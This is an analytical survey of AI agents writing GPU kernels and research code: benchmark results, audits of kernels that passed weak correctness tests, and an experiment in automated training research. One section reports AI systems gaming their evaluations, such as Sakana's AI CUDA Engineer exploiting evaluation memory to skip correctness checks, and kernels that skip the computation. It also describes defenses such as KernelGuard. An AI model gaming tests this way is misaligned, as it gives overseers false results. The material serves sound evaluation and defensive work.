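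JustGoal's gains were larger where experts had done less work. On the forward pass of attention, which specialists have rewritten for each chip generation, its kernel ran at only 0.77 times the speed of FlashAttention-4, although a specialized Nvidia agent had beaten that library by 18%. On Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent layer that can replace attention, JustGoal's kernel was 2.34 times as fast as the existing library kernel. Agents therefore appear to help most on problems that few people have worked on, which include any new layer.

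### Several GPUs

All of these results are for a single GPU. On several GPUs, a kernel also has to move data between them at the right time, and a mistake can leave every GPU waiting for the others. Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026) tests models on 87 problems of this kind from real software, including libraries for training large models. The model gets a program that uses PyTorch and NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs. It has to replace the program with a kernel that reads and writes the other GPUs' memory directly.

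GPT-5.5 did best in June 2026. With one attempt per problem, it solved 28 problems and beat the baseline on 22. With three attempts, it solved 36 and beat the baseline on 27, or 31% of all the problems. The successes were mostly on patterns common in open-source code. Weaker models often wrote code that didn't compile, while stronger ones more often wrote kernels that ran but returned wrong results or deadlocked. Together AI concludes that the models had trouble working out which chip holds which data and in what order the chips should communicate.

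Feedback helped here too. Gemini 3 Pro went from 24 correct solutions to 35 when it could run tests and revise its code, and 26 of the 35 beat the baseline, but it stopped improving after about 20 rounds. Kernels that beat the baseline can still be far from the hardware limit. One that combines a matrix multiplication with communication took 88 microseconds, compared with 321 for the baseline and an estimated limit of 5.

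These models are now a generation old, and the gains on single chips since then suggest that newer ones would do better. But CompoundingKernel, ForgeKernel and JustGoal all worked on single-chip problems, so they provide little direct evidence about code for many GPUs. A new training procedure for a large model needs such code, and models do worst on it in the benchmarks.

### New operations or faster old ones

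In KernelBench, SOL-ExecBench and ParallelKernelBench, agents find faster ways to compute known mathematical operations. Each task comes with a working program that defines the correct output, and the problems in SOL-ExecBench come from existing models.

Many of the kernels are new, however. Stanford Scaling Intelligence notes that many KernelBench tasks had no human-written kernel, and Qu and colleagues say the same of most fused and low-precision operations that could use the B200's latest features. Neither gives a count. Together AI names three cases where a model wrote a fast kernel for a task that had no optimized public version. One of these tasks, from Nvidia's software for GRPO training, is to compute token probabilities when the vocabulary is spread over several chips. The PyTorch version first gathers the whole vocabulary on each chip, and Gemini 3 Pro's kernel avoids this step.

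For AI-driven research, the more relevant kind of novelty is a kernel that nobody has written. A system that invents a new attention mechanism can usually write it in slow PyTorch first and use this prototype as the reference, as in the benchmarks. In the earlier example, where attention takes a fifth of each training step, the slow prototype made the step 80% longer. If an agent writes a kernel that takes at most 20% longer than normal attention, the step is at most 4% longer, and the comparison between the two mechanisms becomes nearly fair. The results from late 2026 make this realistic for an operation on one chip, but training also needs a backward pass, and only 46 of SOL-ExecBench's 235 problems involve one. Any mistake in the prototype will also carry over to the new kernel, because the tests treat the prototype's output as correct.

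The time needed to optimize kernels is harder to avoid. JustGoal's agents had up to 24 hours for each operation, while the DiscoPOP search tested each new loss function with about half an hour of training on eight GPUs. A research system that tries a hundred variants of a layer may need a new kernel for each, and optimizing a kernel for a day can take far longer than running the experiment that needs it. The system could start with rough kernels and optimize only those for the most promising variants, but a variant with a slow kernel would then have to look promising before the system had tested it at full speed.

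## Audits of kernels that passed their tests

A kernel's speedup counts only if the kernel is correct, and most benchmarks decide that with a simple test. They run the kernel on a few random inputs of one fixed size and compare each output number y with PyTorch's answer r. KernelBench originally accepted a kernel if every number satisfied

$$|y-r|\le 0.01+0.01\,|r|.$$

The fixed allowance of 0.01 is too loose when the correct values are small. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal found in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) that an all-zero output passes on 4 of 60 single-operation tasks. One kernel in their results had a recorded speedup of 283 but had written only 0.3% of its output. Earlier work cited by Zhang and colleagues in KernelBench-Verified found that KernelBench overestimated correctness on single operations by 31%.

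A few faulty kernels make a benchmark score somewhat too high. They do more damage in a research system, which trains models with them and may attribute the kernels' errors to the idea being tested.

### Twelve checks on 2,638 kernels

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) rechecked kernels that another system had already accepted. The kernels come from a public dataset of 8,920 examples released with *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a project that trains language models to write Triton. Each kernel is meant to replace a particular PyTorch module.

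Shah and Shrestha selected operations common in sequence models, such as matrix multiplication, softmax and sums. They kept the kernels with a recorded speedup, which is the dataset's only sign that a kernel passed its original test. After they removed kernels that failed because of the audit's own software, 2,638 remained.

| Group | What the kernel must do | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Match PyTorch on varied inputs, including very large and very small ones | 23.6% |
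| Values | Work on arrays of other sizes | 18.1% |
| Values | Give correct gradients | Not tested |
| Sums | Keep rounding errors within a calculated bound | 13.7% |
| Sums | Handle a list designed to expose a bad order of addition | 5.3% |
| Sums | Give identical results in five runs | 4.9% |
| Precision | Stay accurate in three number formats | 11.3% |
| Precision | Keep a 32-bit running total when the inputs have 16 bits | 13.8% |
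| Special values | Return NaN or infinity wherever PyTorch does | 34.2% |
| Special values | Treat numbers extremely close to zero as PyTorch does | 9.3% |
| Hardware | Leave the output on the same device as the input | 1.8% |
| Hardware | Fit the chip's registers and memory | Not tested |

Each percentage covers only the kernels to which the check applied. Two checks applied to no kernels, because the dataset contains only forward passes and no information from the compiler.

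The precision checks catch errors that a small test can miss. In the 16-bit format fp16, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, because the format has no number between 2,048 and 2,050. A kernel that adds up ones with an fp16 running total therefore gives the right answer for 1,000 ones but returns 2,048 for 4,096 ones.

Of the kernels, 62.1% failed at least one check, and 39.5% (1,043 kernels) failed in ways that Shah and Shrestha say would count as failures under any numerical tolerance. These kernels returned an ordinary number where PyTorch returned NaN or infinity, gave different results on identical runs, reused memory that still held an earlier output, or crashed.

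KernelBench's original test accepted 93.7% of the same kernels. It passed 1,487 kernels that the audit failed, and failed only 14 that the audit passed. With a tolerance 100 times stricter for 32-bit numbers, it still passed 1,263 kernels that the audit failed.

### How serious the failures are

Most of the 39.5% comes from one check of how kernels handle NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN when its input is NaN, but a kernel that uses CUDA's `fmaxf` function to take the larger of the input and zero returns zero, because `fmaxf` ignores a NaN if the other number is valid. Of the 1,043 kernels, 868 failed this check. Without it, the 39.5% figure falls to 8.7%.

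Such a kernel can be accurate on ordinary inputs, and its author may have meant it only for those. But NaN and infinity are useful warnings in training. A common method for training in fp16 skips an update when the gradients contain either one, and it can't do this if a kernel has replaced those values with ordinary numbers. Shah and Shrestha found two bugs in their own code because NaNs appeared, one of them about 250 steps into a training run.

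Even the 8.7% probably includes some harmless kernels. Of the 229 kernels it covers, 126 failed because their output differed across five runs. When many GPU threads add to one total, they may finish in a different order each time, and rounding then changes the last digits. Some of PyTorch's own operations behave this way. Excluding those 126 kernels leaves 103, or 3.9%.

However, these strict counts leave out most kernels that return a wrong but ordinary number, since those could in theory pass under a loose enough tolerance. They also leave out most kernels that work at only one size, which would fail if a researcher changed the batch size or text length. Without the NaN check, 42.9% of the kernels still fail at least one of the other checks. The share that is unsafe for training is therefore probably well above 8.7%, but the audit doesn't give an exact figure.

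Shah and Shrestha give four arguments that their checks are not too strict. First, seven kernels they wrote themselves passed every applicable check, though they had used six of the seven to set the tolerances, which weakens this evidence. Second, they measured the errors of correct kernels and deliberately damaged ones, and set each tolerance between the two. Most of the gaps were wide, but in one check the damaged kernel's error was only 1.2 times the tolerance.

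Third, they ran KernelBench's official code on 1,030 of the kernels, and its results matched those from their copy of the standard test in 98.5% of cases. This shows that their copy represents the standard test fairly, but not that their own checks are reasonable.

Finally, they hand-traced 31 kernels that the standard test had accepted and the audit had rejected. They judged 16 to be broken, 8 to be wrong only under a strict tolerance, and 7 to be outside the audit's scope. This is the most direct check of the audit's verdicts, and it only partly supports the finding. The sample covered every type of failure and was not random, so the proportions don't carry over to the whole dataset.

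The results also depend on which kernels one audits. In a second collection, 213 CUDA kernels from the company Sakana AI, Shah and Shrestha found that 20.2% failed for reasons other than precision. Most of the failing kernels couldn't handle other sizes, and only one returned wrong values in the main check. Neither collection contains kernels by the strongest models of late 2026, which may make fewer errors, but the standard test has the same gaps whichever model writes the kernel.

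### Bugs planted on purpose

An audit of real kernels can miss errors, so Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted the errors himself. He prepared 15 correct kernels and nine with the kinds of mistakes language models are known to make, such as omitting a square root or overwriting a running total instead of adding to it. He ran each kernel on 30 inputs of varied sizes in each of two number formats and compared the results with a 64-bit calculation. This test caught all nine faulty kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones.

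One faulty kernel computes softmax, which turns a row of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Like the averaging kernel in KernelBenchX, it fills the empty places in its last block with zeros. Each zero adds 1 to the sum of exponentials, whereas minus infinity would add nothing. For three scores of 1 in a block of four, the kernel returns probabilities of 0.297 instead of 0.333. A row of 256 scores fills its blocks exactly and needs no padding, so the error doesn't appear. The kernel failed 13 of 30 tests on varied sizes but none of 10 tests on regular ones.

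Sarkar reports that a standard fixed-size test accepted all nine faulty kernels. It could have accepted some of them only with a very loose tolerance. One kernel omits the factor of 0.5 in GELU, a function used between layers, so it returns 1.68 instead of 0.84 for an input of 1. KernelBench's rule would reject that output. The study is more convincing about bugs that appear only at certain sizes. Because Sarkar chose the bugs, the study shows which errors a test can miss but doesn't measure how often models make them.

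### Kernels that exploit the test

Weak tests are more dangerous when a search optimizes for speed, because the search keeps the fastest kernel that passes. A kernel can be very fast because it skips the computation, like the ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged.

The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The system used several language models and an evolutionary search to turn PyTorch operations into CUDA kernels. The company claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common PyTorch operations. In the accompanying paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported a median speedup of 1.52 times on the 186 of 250 KernelBench tasks where the system succeeded, and speedups of 50 times or more on a few. They also released more than 17,000 kernels as a verified dataset.

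Within days, outsiders tried and failed to reproduce the speedups Sakana AI had claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. In a correction quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), the company said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, as well as other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana AI apologized, strengthened its tests and promised a revised paper.

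Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a memory exploit can work. The kernel does nothing, and the test reads the kernel's output from memory that still holds the reference answer, so it compares the reference answer with itself.

In the September 2025 revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13. When they removed the tasks that a kernel could exploit, the average fell to 1.49. The system could write faster kernels, but more than half of the apparent speedup came from the flawed tasks.

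Similar problems continued after Sakana's correction. *Dr. Kernel* shows a program that contained a Triton kernel but never called it, and that also skipped the real calculation. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel, written by the company's own agent, that appeared to be 104 times faster than PyTorch. The kernel was reading garbage from memory, and it passed until Wafer added a check that repeated runs give the same result. Variation between runs can also come from harmless rounding.

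People who run kernel competitions now use several defenses together. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) describes KernelGuard, a system that combines fixed rules, a comparison with the hardware limit, and a language model that looks for cheating. When the model flags a new trick with high confidence, the system adds a fixed rule to catch it. In three live competitions, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% to 0.37% after KernelGuard was introduced. Those percentages don't include tricks that nobody has recognized yet.

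Unlike a test, a proof can cover every input. In *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), language models write proofs that a kernel computes the same function as its PyTorch version, and the proof checker Lean verifies them. With Claude Opus 5.5, the method proved all five fused kernels in one benchmark correct. It also verified nine of ten kernels from widely used software and found a new bug in the tenth, where threads could read and write the same memory in an unpredictable order.

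The proofs treat numbers as exact, so they don't cover rounding. A kernel that keeps its running total in fp16 could be proved correct and still return 2,048 for the sum of 4,096 ones. The proofs also treat the PyTorch version as correct, as tests do.

### Wrong gradients and slow learning

Training with a new layer at full speed requires a backward kernel, but few of these results cover one. Neither the original AI CUDA Engineer's kernels nor those in Shah and Shrestha's audit computed gradients.

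A faulty backward kernel is hard to notice because the model may still learn. Let g be the true gradient, ĝ the gradient that the kernel returns, and η the step size. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the loss changes by about

$$\Delta L\approx-\eta\,(g\cdot\hat g),$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The loss falls whenever this sum is positive, even if ĝ is badly wrong. If a kernel returns correct gradients for half of a layer's weights and zeros for the rest, the sum is still positive. Half of the layer then stays at its random starting values, unless something else such as weight decay changes them, while the rest of the model learns around it.

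In the one-weight example from the start of this report, the weight begins at 3 and the right value is 5. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent closes 90% of the gap in 28 steps. If the backward pass returns only half the true gradient, closing 90% of the gap takes 57 steps. The loss falls smoothly in both cases, and nothing crashes. In a training run of fixed length, a new layer with this bug would look worse than the old one, and a research system would probably drop it.

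The choice of optimizer can also hide an error. AdamW divides each step by a running average of the gradient's size, so halving every gradient makes almost no difference. It can't correct gradients that are zero or point in the wrong direction. A model using the faulty kernel might therefore train well with one optimizer and badly with another, and a researcher could mistake the difference for a property of the new layer.

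The standard check is to move a weight slightly in both directions and see how the loss changes. In the example, the losses at 3.01 and 2.99 are 15.8404 and 16.1604. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives −16, the correct gradient. The check doesn't work well in the low-precision formats that fast kernels use. If the weight moves by only 0.0001, both losses round to 16 in fp16 and the gradient appears to be zero. Researchers can instead compare a fast kernel's gradients with those of a slow 64-bit version.

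Errors in backward kernels can also survive because fewer people run them. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) describes two defects in a fast backward kernel in MLX, Apple's machine learning library. The kernel used the wrong memory positions for the stored weights and read data without checking its bounds. Ordinary users never encountered these defects because the library used the chip's matrix hardware only for the forward pass and ran the backward pass on a slower general kernel. All earlier bug reports about these kernels concerned running finished models. Repairing the fast kernel and using it made whole training steps 1.55 times faster on average.

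### The Mamba-3 backward pass

Mamba-3 is a recurrent layer that can replace attention in a language model. According to *Mamba-3 Part 1* on Tri Dao's blog, it makes the running state more expressive, partly by using complex numbers, with little effect on text generation speed. Dao, one of its developers, also wrote the first FlashAttention, so the official code came from people unusually skilled in GPU programming.

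The official Mamba-3 backward kernel still failed to compile at normal settings on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These chips have a small memory reserved for matrix multiplication, with 512 columns, and the Triton compiler requested 544. The program then fell back to a setting with fewer threads, which a user on GitHub reported was 38.7 times slower.

Shah and Shrestha reproduced the memory failure on a B200 chip. The failure eliminated 18 of the configurations the program tries, and all the remaining ones used the smallest number of threads. They didn't find a second compiler error that the GitHub report blamed. Triton's developers merged a fix for the memory problem on May 1, 2026, but did not include it in the 3.7 releases.

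Shah and Shrestha wrote the replacement kernels by hand, so the case isn't evidence that a language model can do this work. Their six Triton kernels avoid the matrix instruction that caused the failure. They compared each kernel's results with those of a slow reference derived from the equations, then ran their twelve checks, this time including the one for gradients.

The new kernels compile at settings where the official one fails, but they are about four times slower than the official kernel's slow path. They compile because they avoid the matrix instruction, which is also the hardware's main source of speed. A researcher who only wants to train quickly would still do better with the official code.

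They also wrote a backward kernel that does use Blackwell's matrix hardware, for a related family of layers that includes Gated DeltaNet. Its largest error relative to a 64-bit calculation was about 0.33%, within their 0.5% limit, except at one size, where it reached 0.52%. After they fixed an overflow, training runs produced no NaNs. But although specialists wrote it, the kernel was about 8 times slower than the standard library on texts of 512 tokens and 78 times slower on texts of 2,048.

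### Backward kernels written by models

There is less evidence about backward kernels that language models write. In their revised paper, Lange, Sun and colleagues tested models from 2025 on both forward and backward kernels. The best forward kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, but the gains for backward kernels were smaller. The researchers suggest this is because models have probably seen few backward kernels in training and because the code is more complicated. A backward kernel often has to recalculate intermediate results that a fused forward kernel didn't store.

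Shah and Shrestha also trained a language model to improve kernels by editing their code, rewarding speed only if the kernel passed every check. Of 320 edits, 208 could not be applied because the model failed to reproduce the lines to be replaced. Another 52 gave correct kernels that were no faster, 37 gave wrong results, and the rest failed to run. These results are weak evidence about the best current models, which rarely have trouble copying a line of code.

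RSI-Bench's *Mamba-3 SISO Long-Ragged Multi-Chunk Joint States Full VJP* records a more successful attempt. An agent had to speed up a Mamba-3 layer in PyTorch, including gradients for all 11 inputs. It tried 35 versions in 156 minutes, at a cost of $37. The final version ran 7.33 times as fast as the starting code on hidden test cases, while a human expert's version ran 10.20 times as fast.

The agent got most of this speedup without writing a backward kernel. Its tenth version rearranged the program so that PyTorch's compiler could produce the whole backward pass, which raised the speedup from 1.35 to 3.04. Another large gain came from letting the compiler search longer for fast kernels, and the benchmark didn't count the search time.

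This is only one run on one task, but it suggests a practical way around the problem. If the compiler can derive a reasonably fast backward pass, a model needs to write only the forward pass correctly. The gradients still need checking, because a change to the forward code can make them less accurate. The benchmark rejected one version for this reason after the agent rewrote how the layer's memory fades over time, though a test that compared only the outputs might have accepted it.

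## An experiment that let models code and test their own training ideas

In an experiment published in January 2026, Si and colleagues ran the whole research loop, from proposal to result, whereas benchmarks usually supply the idea and grade only the code. They also gave the same ideas to two programmers, which makes the experiment the most direct evidence on how coding ability limits this kind of research.

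### Two programs to improve

The first task starts from nanoGPT, a small program that trains a language model with GPT-2's design and 124 million weights on web text. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people compete to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text as fast as possible using eight H100 chips. Si and colleagues instead gave every idea the same 25 minutes of training and scored it as 1 divided by the final loss. The unmodified program reached a loss of 3.255, for a score of 0.307. The team measured the time to reach 3.28 only for the best recipe.

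In the second task, the models had to improve a GRPO program that trains Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model, to solve math problems. Each idea had a fixed training time on one GPU, and its score was the highest validation accuracy the trained model reached during the run. The unmodified program scored 48.0%. The evaluation code was in a separate file that the implementer could not change.

An idea could be anything from a new step size to a new architecture. The implementer received the idea, the ideator's notes on what to change in the code, and the baseline program. It wrote ten patches in parallel and could revise each one up to twice if it didn't fit the existing files. It could not use tools, install libraries or see the error messages from programs that crashed. Coding agents in late 2026 can normally do all of these things, so the completion rates show what a language model can do when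 it writes research code without them.

### The same ideas, a different programmer

Si and colleagues first had each model propose 50 ideas per task and write the code for them. On nanoGPT, Claude-4.5-Opus and Claude-4.5-Sonnet completed about 90% or more of their ideas, and GPT-5 completed fewer. On each task, the best of the 50 ideas already beat the baseline. Sonnet reached 60.4% on the GRPO task, and Opus reached a loss of 3.237 on nanoGPT.

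Then the team gave the ideas of several models to GPT-5 to implement. Sonnet's results show what difference the programmer made:

| Who implemented Sonnet's 50 ideas | Completed on GRPO | Completed on nanoGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 84% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 42% | 78% |

Both models coded the same ideas, so Sonnet can't have raised its completion rate by proposing easier ones. On the GRPO task, replacing Sonnet with GPT-5 as the programmer cut the number of completed ideas from 42 to 21. The difference on nanoGPT was only six ideas, which could be partly chance. A search that used GPT-5 as its programmer would have recorded half of Sonnet's completed GRPO ideas as failures.

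The comparison doesn't show that GPT-5 is a worse programmer in general, because Sonnet wrote the notes on what to change, and a model may follow its own notes more easily. The implementer also submitted the first patch that could be applied to the files and discarded the rest. If a second patch also had a 42% chance of running, independently of the first, trying it after a crash would have raised GPT-5's rate to 66%.

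Completion rates also don't measure whether the ideas that weren't completed were any good. Weaker combinations of models could still find improvements. When GPT-5 wrote the code for its ideas, the open model Qwen3-235B reached a loss of 3.238 on nanoGPT, practically the same as Opus reached with its own code.

### What the search found

In the main search, each model implemented its own ideas for ten rounds, with 50 ideas per round on the GRPO task and 80 on nanoGPT. At first, half of the new ideas in a round were variations on earlier successes, and this share grew over time. With GPT-5 on nanoGPT, this search did clearly better than sampling the same number of independent ideas, so the model was using the earlier results.

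| Task | Baseline | Best found by search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| nanoGPT, time to a loss of 3.28 | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result on the GRPO task comes from students in a Stanford course who had the same assignment and training time. Sonnet's lead is only 0.6 points, and its reported score is the highest validation accuracy among the 500 ideas searched, so the two results are best seen as equal.

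On nanoGPT, the search made training 1.8 times as fast, while people had made it 17 times as fast by December 2025. The comparison somewhat favors people, because many of them had worked on the contest for more than a year and the search was optimizing the loss after 25 minutes rather than speed. But a gap this large means that the search did not find, or could not build, many of the possible improvements.

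Opus found the nanoGPT recipe in the ninth round. It widens and gates some layers, adds connections that skip four or eight layers, and evaluates a running average of the weights instead of the latest ones. Its settings are also finely tuned, such as 173 warm-up steps instead of 256. All of these changes use ordinary PyTorch operations. If the baseline has GPT-2's usual dimensions, the wider layers and a separate output table enlarge the model from 124 million weights to about 210 million. Part of the gain may therefore come from training a larger model in the same time.

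Sonnet found its GRPO recipe in the second round and never improved on it. The recipe used a simpler loss that the program already contained, with settings that Sonnet tuned. GPT-5 also stopped improving early. Only Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on.

### Settings and algorithms

Si and colleagues had a language model classify every idea as either a settings change, if the existing program already supported it, or algorithmic, if it needed new code. The averages below include only ideas whose runs completed. Higher is better for GRPO accuracy, and lower is better for nanoGPT loss.

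| Task and model | Share that only changed settings | Average: settings | Average: algorithmic | Best: settings | Best: algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, GPT-5 | 5.0% | 45.0% | 44.5% | 50.2% | 60.0% |
| GRPO, Sonnet | 41.1% | 48.4% | 45.0% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| GRPO, Opus | 3.7% | 44.4% | 46.5% | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| nanoGPT, GPT-5 | 15.4% | 3.254 | 3.894 | 3.195 | 3.170 |
| nanoGPT, Sonnet | 31.3% | 3.251 | 3.679 | 3.208 | 3.208 |
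| nanoGPT, Opus | 8.7% | 3.329 | 3.419 | 3.147 | 3.141 |

The nanoGPT results for GPT-5 and Opus fit the expected-value model, in which complex ideas do worse on average but produce the best results. GPT-5's algorithmic ideas averaged a loss of 3.894, far worse than the baseline's 3.255, but one of them gave its best result. But Opus's two best results are nearly equal, and Sonnet's results on the GRPO task contradict the pattern. Sonnet proposed by far the most settings changes of any model, and one of them got the highest score overall.

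On that task, the other two models proposed algorithmic changes about 95% of the time and finished roughly eight or more points behind. Better judgment about what to tune would have helped them more than better programming.

### What the completed code actually did

Si and colleagues print the full code for four completed GRPO ideas, all by Sonnet. In two of the four, the central mechanism has no effect.

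One idea was to find out which tokens mattered most for a correct answer and to train harder on those. The code measures importance by attention weights. With the names shortened, it does this:

```
score = attn.sum(dim=-1)
score = score / score.max(dim=-1, keepdim=True)[0]
loss  = loss * (1 + score)
```

The first line adds up the attention weights that each token gives to other tokens. These always sum to 1, so every token gets a score of 1. The code should have added up the attention that each token receives. As written, the code doubles every token's loss, which makes almost no difference with the AdamW optimizer.

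The program was therefore almost identical to the baseline. It scored 45.2%, 2.8 points lower than the baseline, perhaps because of random variation or the extra time needed to extract the attention weights. The search recorded this as a poor result for the idea, although the program hadn't tested it.

The other idea was to reword each problem in several ways and give the model a bonus for answering all the versions consistently. The function that calculates this bonus has to compare answers to different versions, but the program passes it information about only one answer at a time, so the bonus is always zero. The code that rewords the problems is also faulty. To rename a variable from n to m, it replaces every letter n in the problem, which turns "Find the number" into "Fimd the mumber".

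This program still scored 56.2%, well above the baseline, because it also switched to the simpler loss and raised the step size. Many of Sonnet's later ideas included the same two changes. With them, another of the four, which stores mathematical facts from earlier answers and adds them to later prompts, scored 58.0%. This was ten points above the baseline, but Sonnet reached 69.4% by changing settings alone. To tell whether the memory helped, one would have to compare this run with one that had the same loss and settings but no memory.

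The fourth program does seem to implement its idea, a bonus for answers that differ from others to the same question, but it scored only 19.2%. A likely reason is how GRPO compares answers within a group. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, they normally get equal rewards and the model learns nothing from them. With the bonus, the most unusual wrong answer gets the highest reward, and dividing by the group's small standard deviation turns that slight difference into a large update toward that answer.

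The team chose these four programs as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate the error rate of the whole search. But they show that the completion rate can be well above the share of ideas the implementer built correctly.

### Ideas that never ran

The appendix lists five nanoGPT ideas by Opus that Si and colleagues found interesting but that their implementer could not execute:

- let the model softly repeat the computation of a layer, to simulate a deeper network
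- mix the previous two or three tokens into each position before attention
- penalize attention heads for producing similar outputs
- combine skip connections with learned weights on the ordinary connections between layers
- give more weight in the loss to tokens about which the model is uncertain.

None of these obviously needs a custom kernel, and the last might take only a few lines of PyTorch. The evaluation may have made some of them harder to implement, because its one-token-at-a-time check for leaks from future tokens uses a second version of the forward pass. A change to a layer often has to appear in both versions. For example, if a layer mixes in previous tokens, the second version must store them between steps.

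At least two of the five ideas seem to have been worth testing. Si and colleagues note that mixing in previous tokens resembles the "canon layer", which a human researcher had recently published. The fourth idea resembles part of Opus's winning recipe, which has skip connections and learned weights. The search could therefore fail with one form of an idea and later build something similar, so a failed attempt matters less than it seems to.

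The program for one GRPO idea crashed, probably because of a small mistake in counting groups of answers. Opus proposed limiting the model's updates more tightly for groups with very uneven rewards. In its notes, Opus calculated the number of groups by dividing the number of answers in the current batch by the group size. The baseline program processes four answers at a time, but each group has eight, so the division rounds down to zero and the program can't arrange the answers as the notes require. An agent that saw the error could have measured how much rewards varied within each group before splitting the answers into batches.

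Other failures involved larger changes, such as training an additional model. Si and colleagues conclude that the scope of their experiment "is bounded by the capability of the execution agent". Yang, one of the experiment's two lead authors, repeats this limitation in the doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026) but sees generating good ideas as the main bottleneck. Yang writes that the search "does not yet discover fundamentally new methods", and that the key question is whether AI can generate ideas that work beyond narrow benchmarks.

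### Training a model to propose better ideas

The evolutionary search didn't change the ideator's weights, but Si and colleagues also trained an ideator, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning. They used the standard GRPO algorithm, which was also the subject of one of the two tasks. Each training step used 256 ideas on the GRPO task or 128 on the nanoGPT task. An idea whose code failed got a reward of zero.

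| Task | Average reward at the start | Average reward at the end | Reward of the unmodified program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 40 steps | 0.253 | 0.343 | 0.480 |
| nanoGPT, 68 steps | 0.194 | 0.246 | 0.307 |

The average reward rose on both tasks, but the highest reward in each batch only fluctuated. Even at the end, the average proposal scored lower than the unchanged program.

Most of the rise could have come from fewer failures. If every nanoGPT idea that ran to completion had only matched the baseline, an average of 0.194 would mean that 63% of ideas ran to completion, and 0.246 would mean 80%. The same calculation for the GRPO task gives 53% and 71%. These figures are rough, since some completed ideas did better or worse than the baseline, but they show that the average could rise this much without any improvement in the ideas. Si and colleagues convert the nanoGPT averages into a fall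 in loss from 5.150 to 4.066, which is misleading because it counts every failed program as if it had an infinitely high loss.

The proposals also became more alike. At the start, 51 of 128 nanoGPT proposals used one of two simple ideas, and at the end 119 did. One idea was to replace RMSNorm, an operation that keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady scale, with the similar LayerNorm. The other was to evaluate the model using a running average of its weights.

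The model's reasoning before each proposal also became much shorter. In the first 20 steps, the 30% of ideas with the longest reasoning completed less often than the 30% with the shortest. Si and colleagues suggest that the model learned to shorten its reasoning because longer reasoning led to more complex ideas, which failed more often.

### Why the proposals narrowed

The nanoGPT reward penalized failure heavily. The best recipe in the study had a loss of 3.1407, or a reward of 0.318, which is only 0.011 above the baseline. A crash lowered the reward by 0.307, about 27 times as much as that recipe gained. An idea as good as the best recipe would need code that worked more than 96% of the time to earn a higher average reward than an idea that always ran and matched the baseline. On the GRPO task, where scores varied more, the equivalent figure is 69%.

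GRPO's normalization does not correct this. If 63% of the ideas in a batch match the baseline and the rest fail, an idea that matches the baseline gets an advantage of 0.77, one that equals the best recipe in the study gets 0.84, and a failed idea gets −1.30. Training would therefore reinforce an idea that changed nothing almost as strongly as the best recipe.

Coding difficulty therefore strongly favored simple ideas. But it doesn't fully explain why the model converged on only two, because many other simple ideas would have run. Those two already made up 40% of its proposals before training. GRPO reinforces ideas that the model samples, so a common idea with an above-average score receives far more reinforcement than a rare one. Every training example also used the same prompt, so nothing in the task encouraged variety. Si and colleagues point out that similar narrowing happens when models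 learn mathematics by reinforcement learning, which doesn't require implementing research ideas.

One of the two ideas, keeping a running average of the weights, was also useful, and the best nanoGPT recipes of Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5 all include it. The problem was that the trained model kept proposing it instead of combining it with other ideas.

Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the GRPO task and stopped each one early:

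- They put results from the previous step into the prompt, which brought no clear improvement.
- They added a reward for longer output. The reasoning then stayed long, but the total reward did not rise.
- They penalized ideas that resembled earlier ones. The ideas stayed varied, and the reward rose about as much as in the main run.

The second result suggests that the shorter reasoning was mostly a symptom. The third shows that keeping ideas varied need not reduce the average reward, though it did not clearly raise it either. None of the three tests changed the zero reward for failed code or gave the model a better programmer.

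The zero reward probably explains most of the drift toward simple ideas, and GRPO and the model's initial habits probably explain why it settled on so few of them. A better implementer would reduce the drift. If every program ran, rewards in a batch would differ only because of the ideas or errors in implementing them, and GRPO would amplify those differences. The model might still settle on whichever good idea it found first.

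### Follow-ups with newer models

Repeating the reinforcement learning run with a stronger coding model would take a lot of compute. The nanoGPT run alone could have used 1,024 GPUs at once, for a total of up to about 29,000 GPU-hours. Later studies have examined parts of the problem with less compute.

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied loops in which a language model edits a training program and keeps each edit that improves a score. The model proposing the edits was usually Claude Opus 4.7, and its weights were not updated based on the results. Each run lasted at most five minutes on one GPU. Two tasks involved fine-tuning small models, one involved training a GPT-2-sized model from scratch, and one involved only editing prompts.

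Over 500 rounds, the number of distinct kinds of edit still fell by 50% to 70%, although the text of the edits stayed as diverse as before. On the instruction-following task, the mix of accepted edits went from the equivalent of nearly six equally common kinds to just over three. Variety also fell with GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.3-70B, and with a different coding framework. Giving failed code zero reward can't have caused the decline here, because no model was being trained on the rewards.

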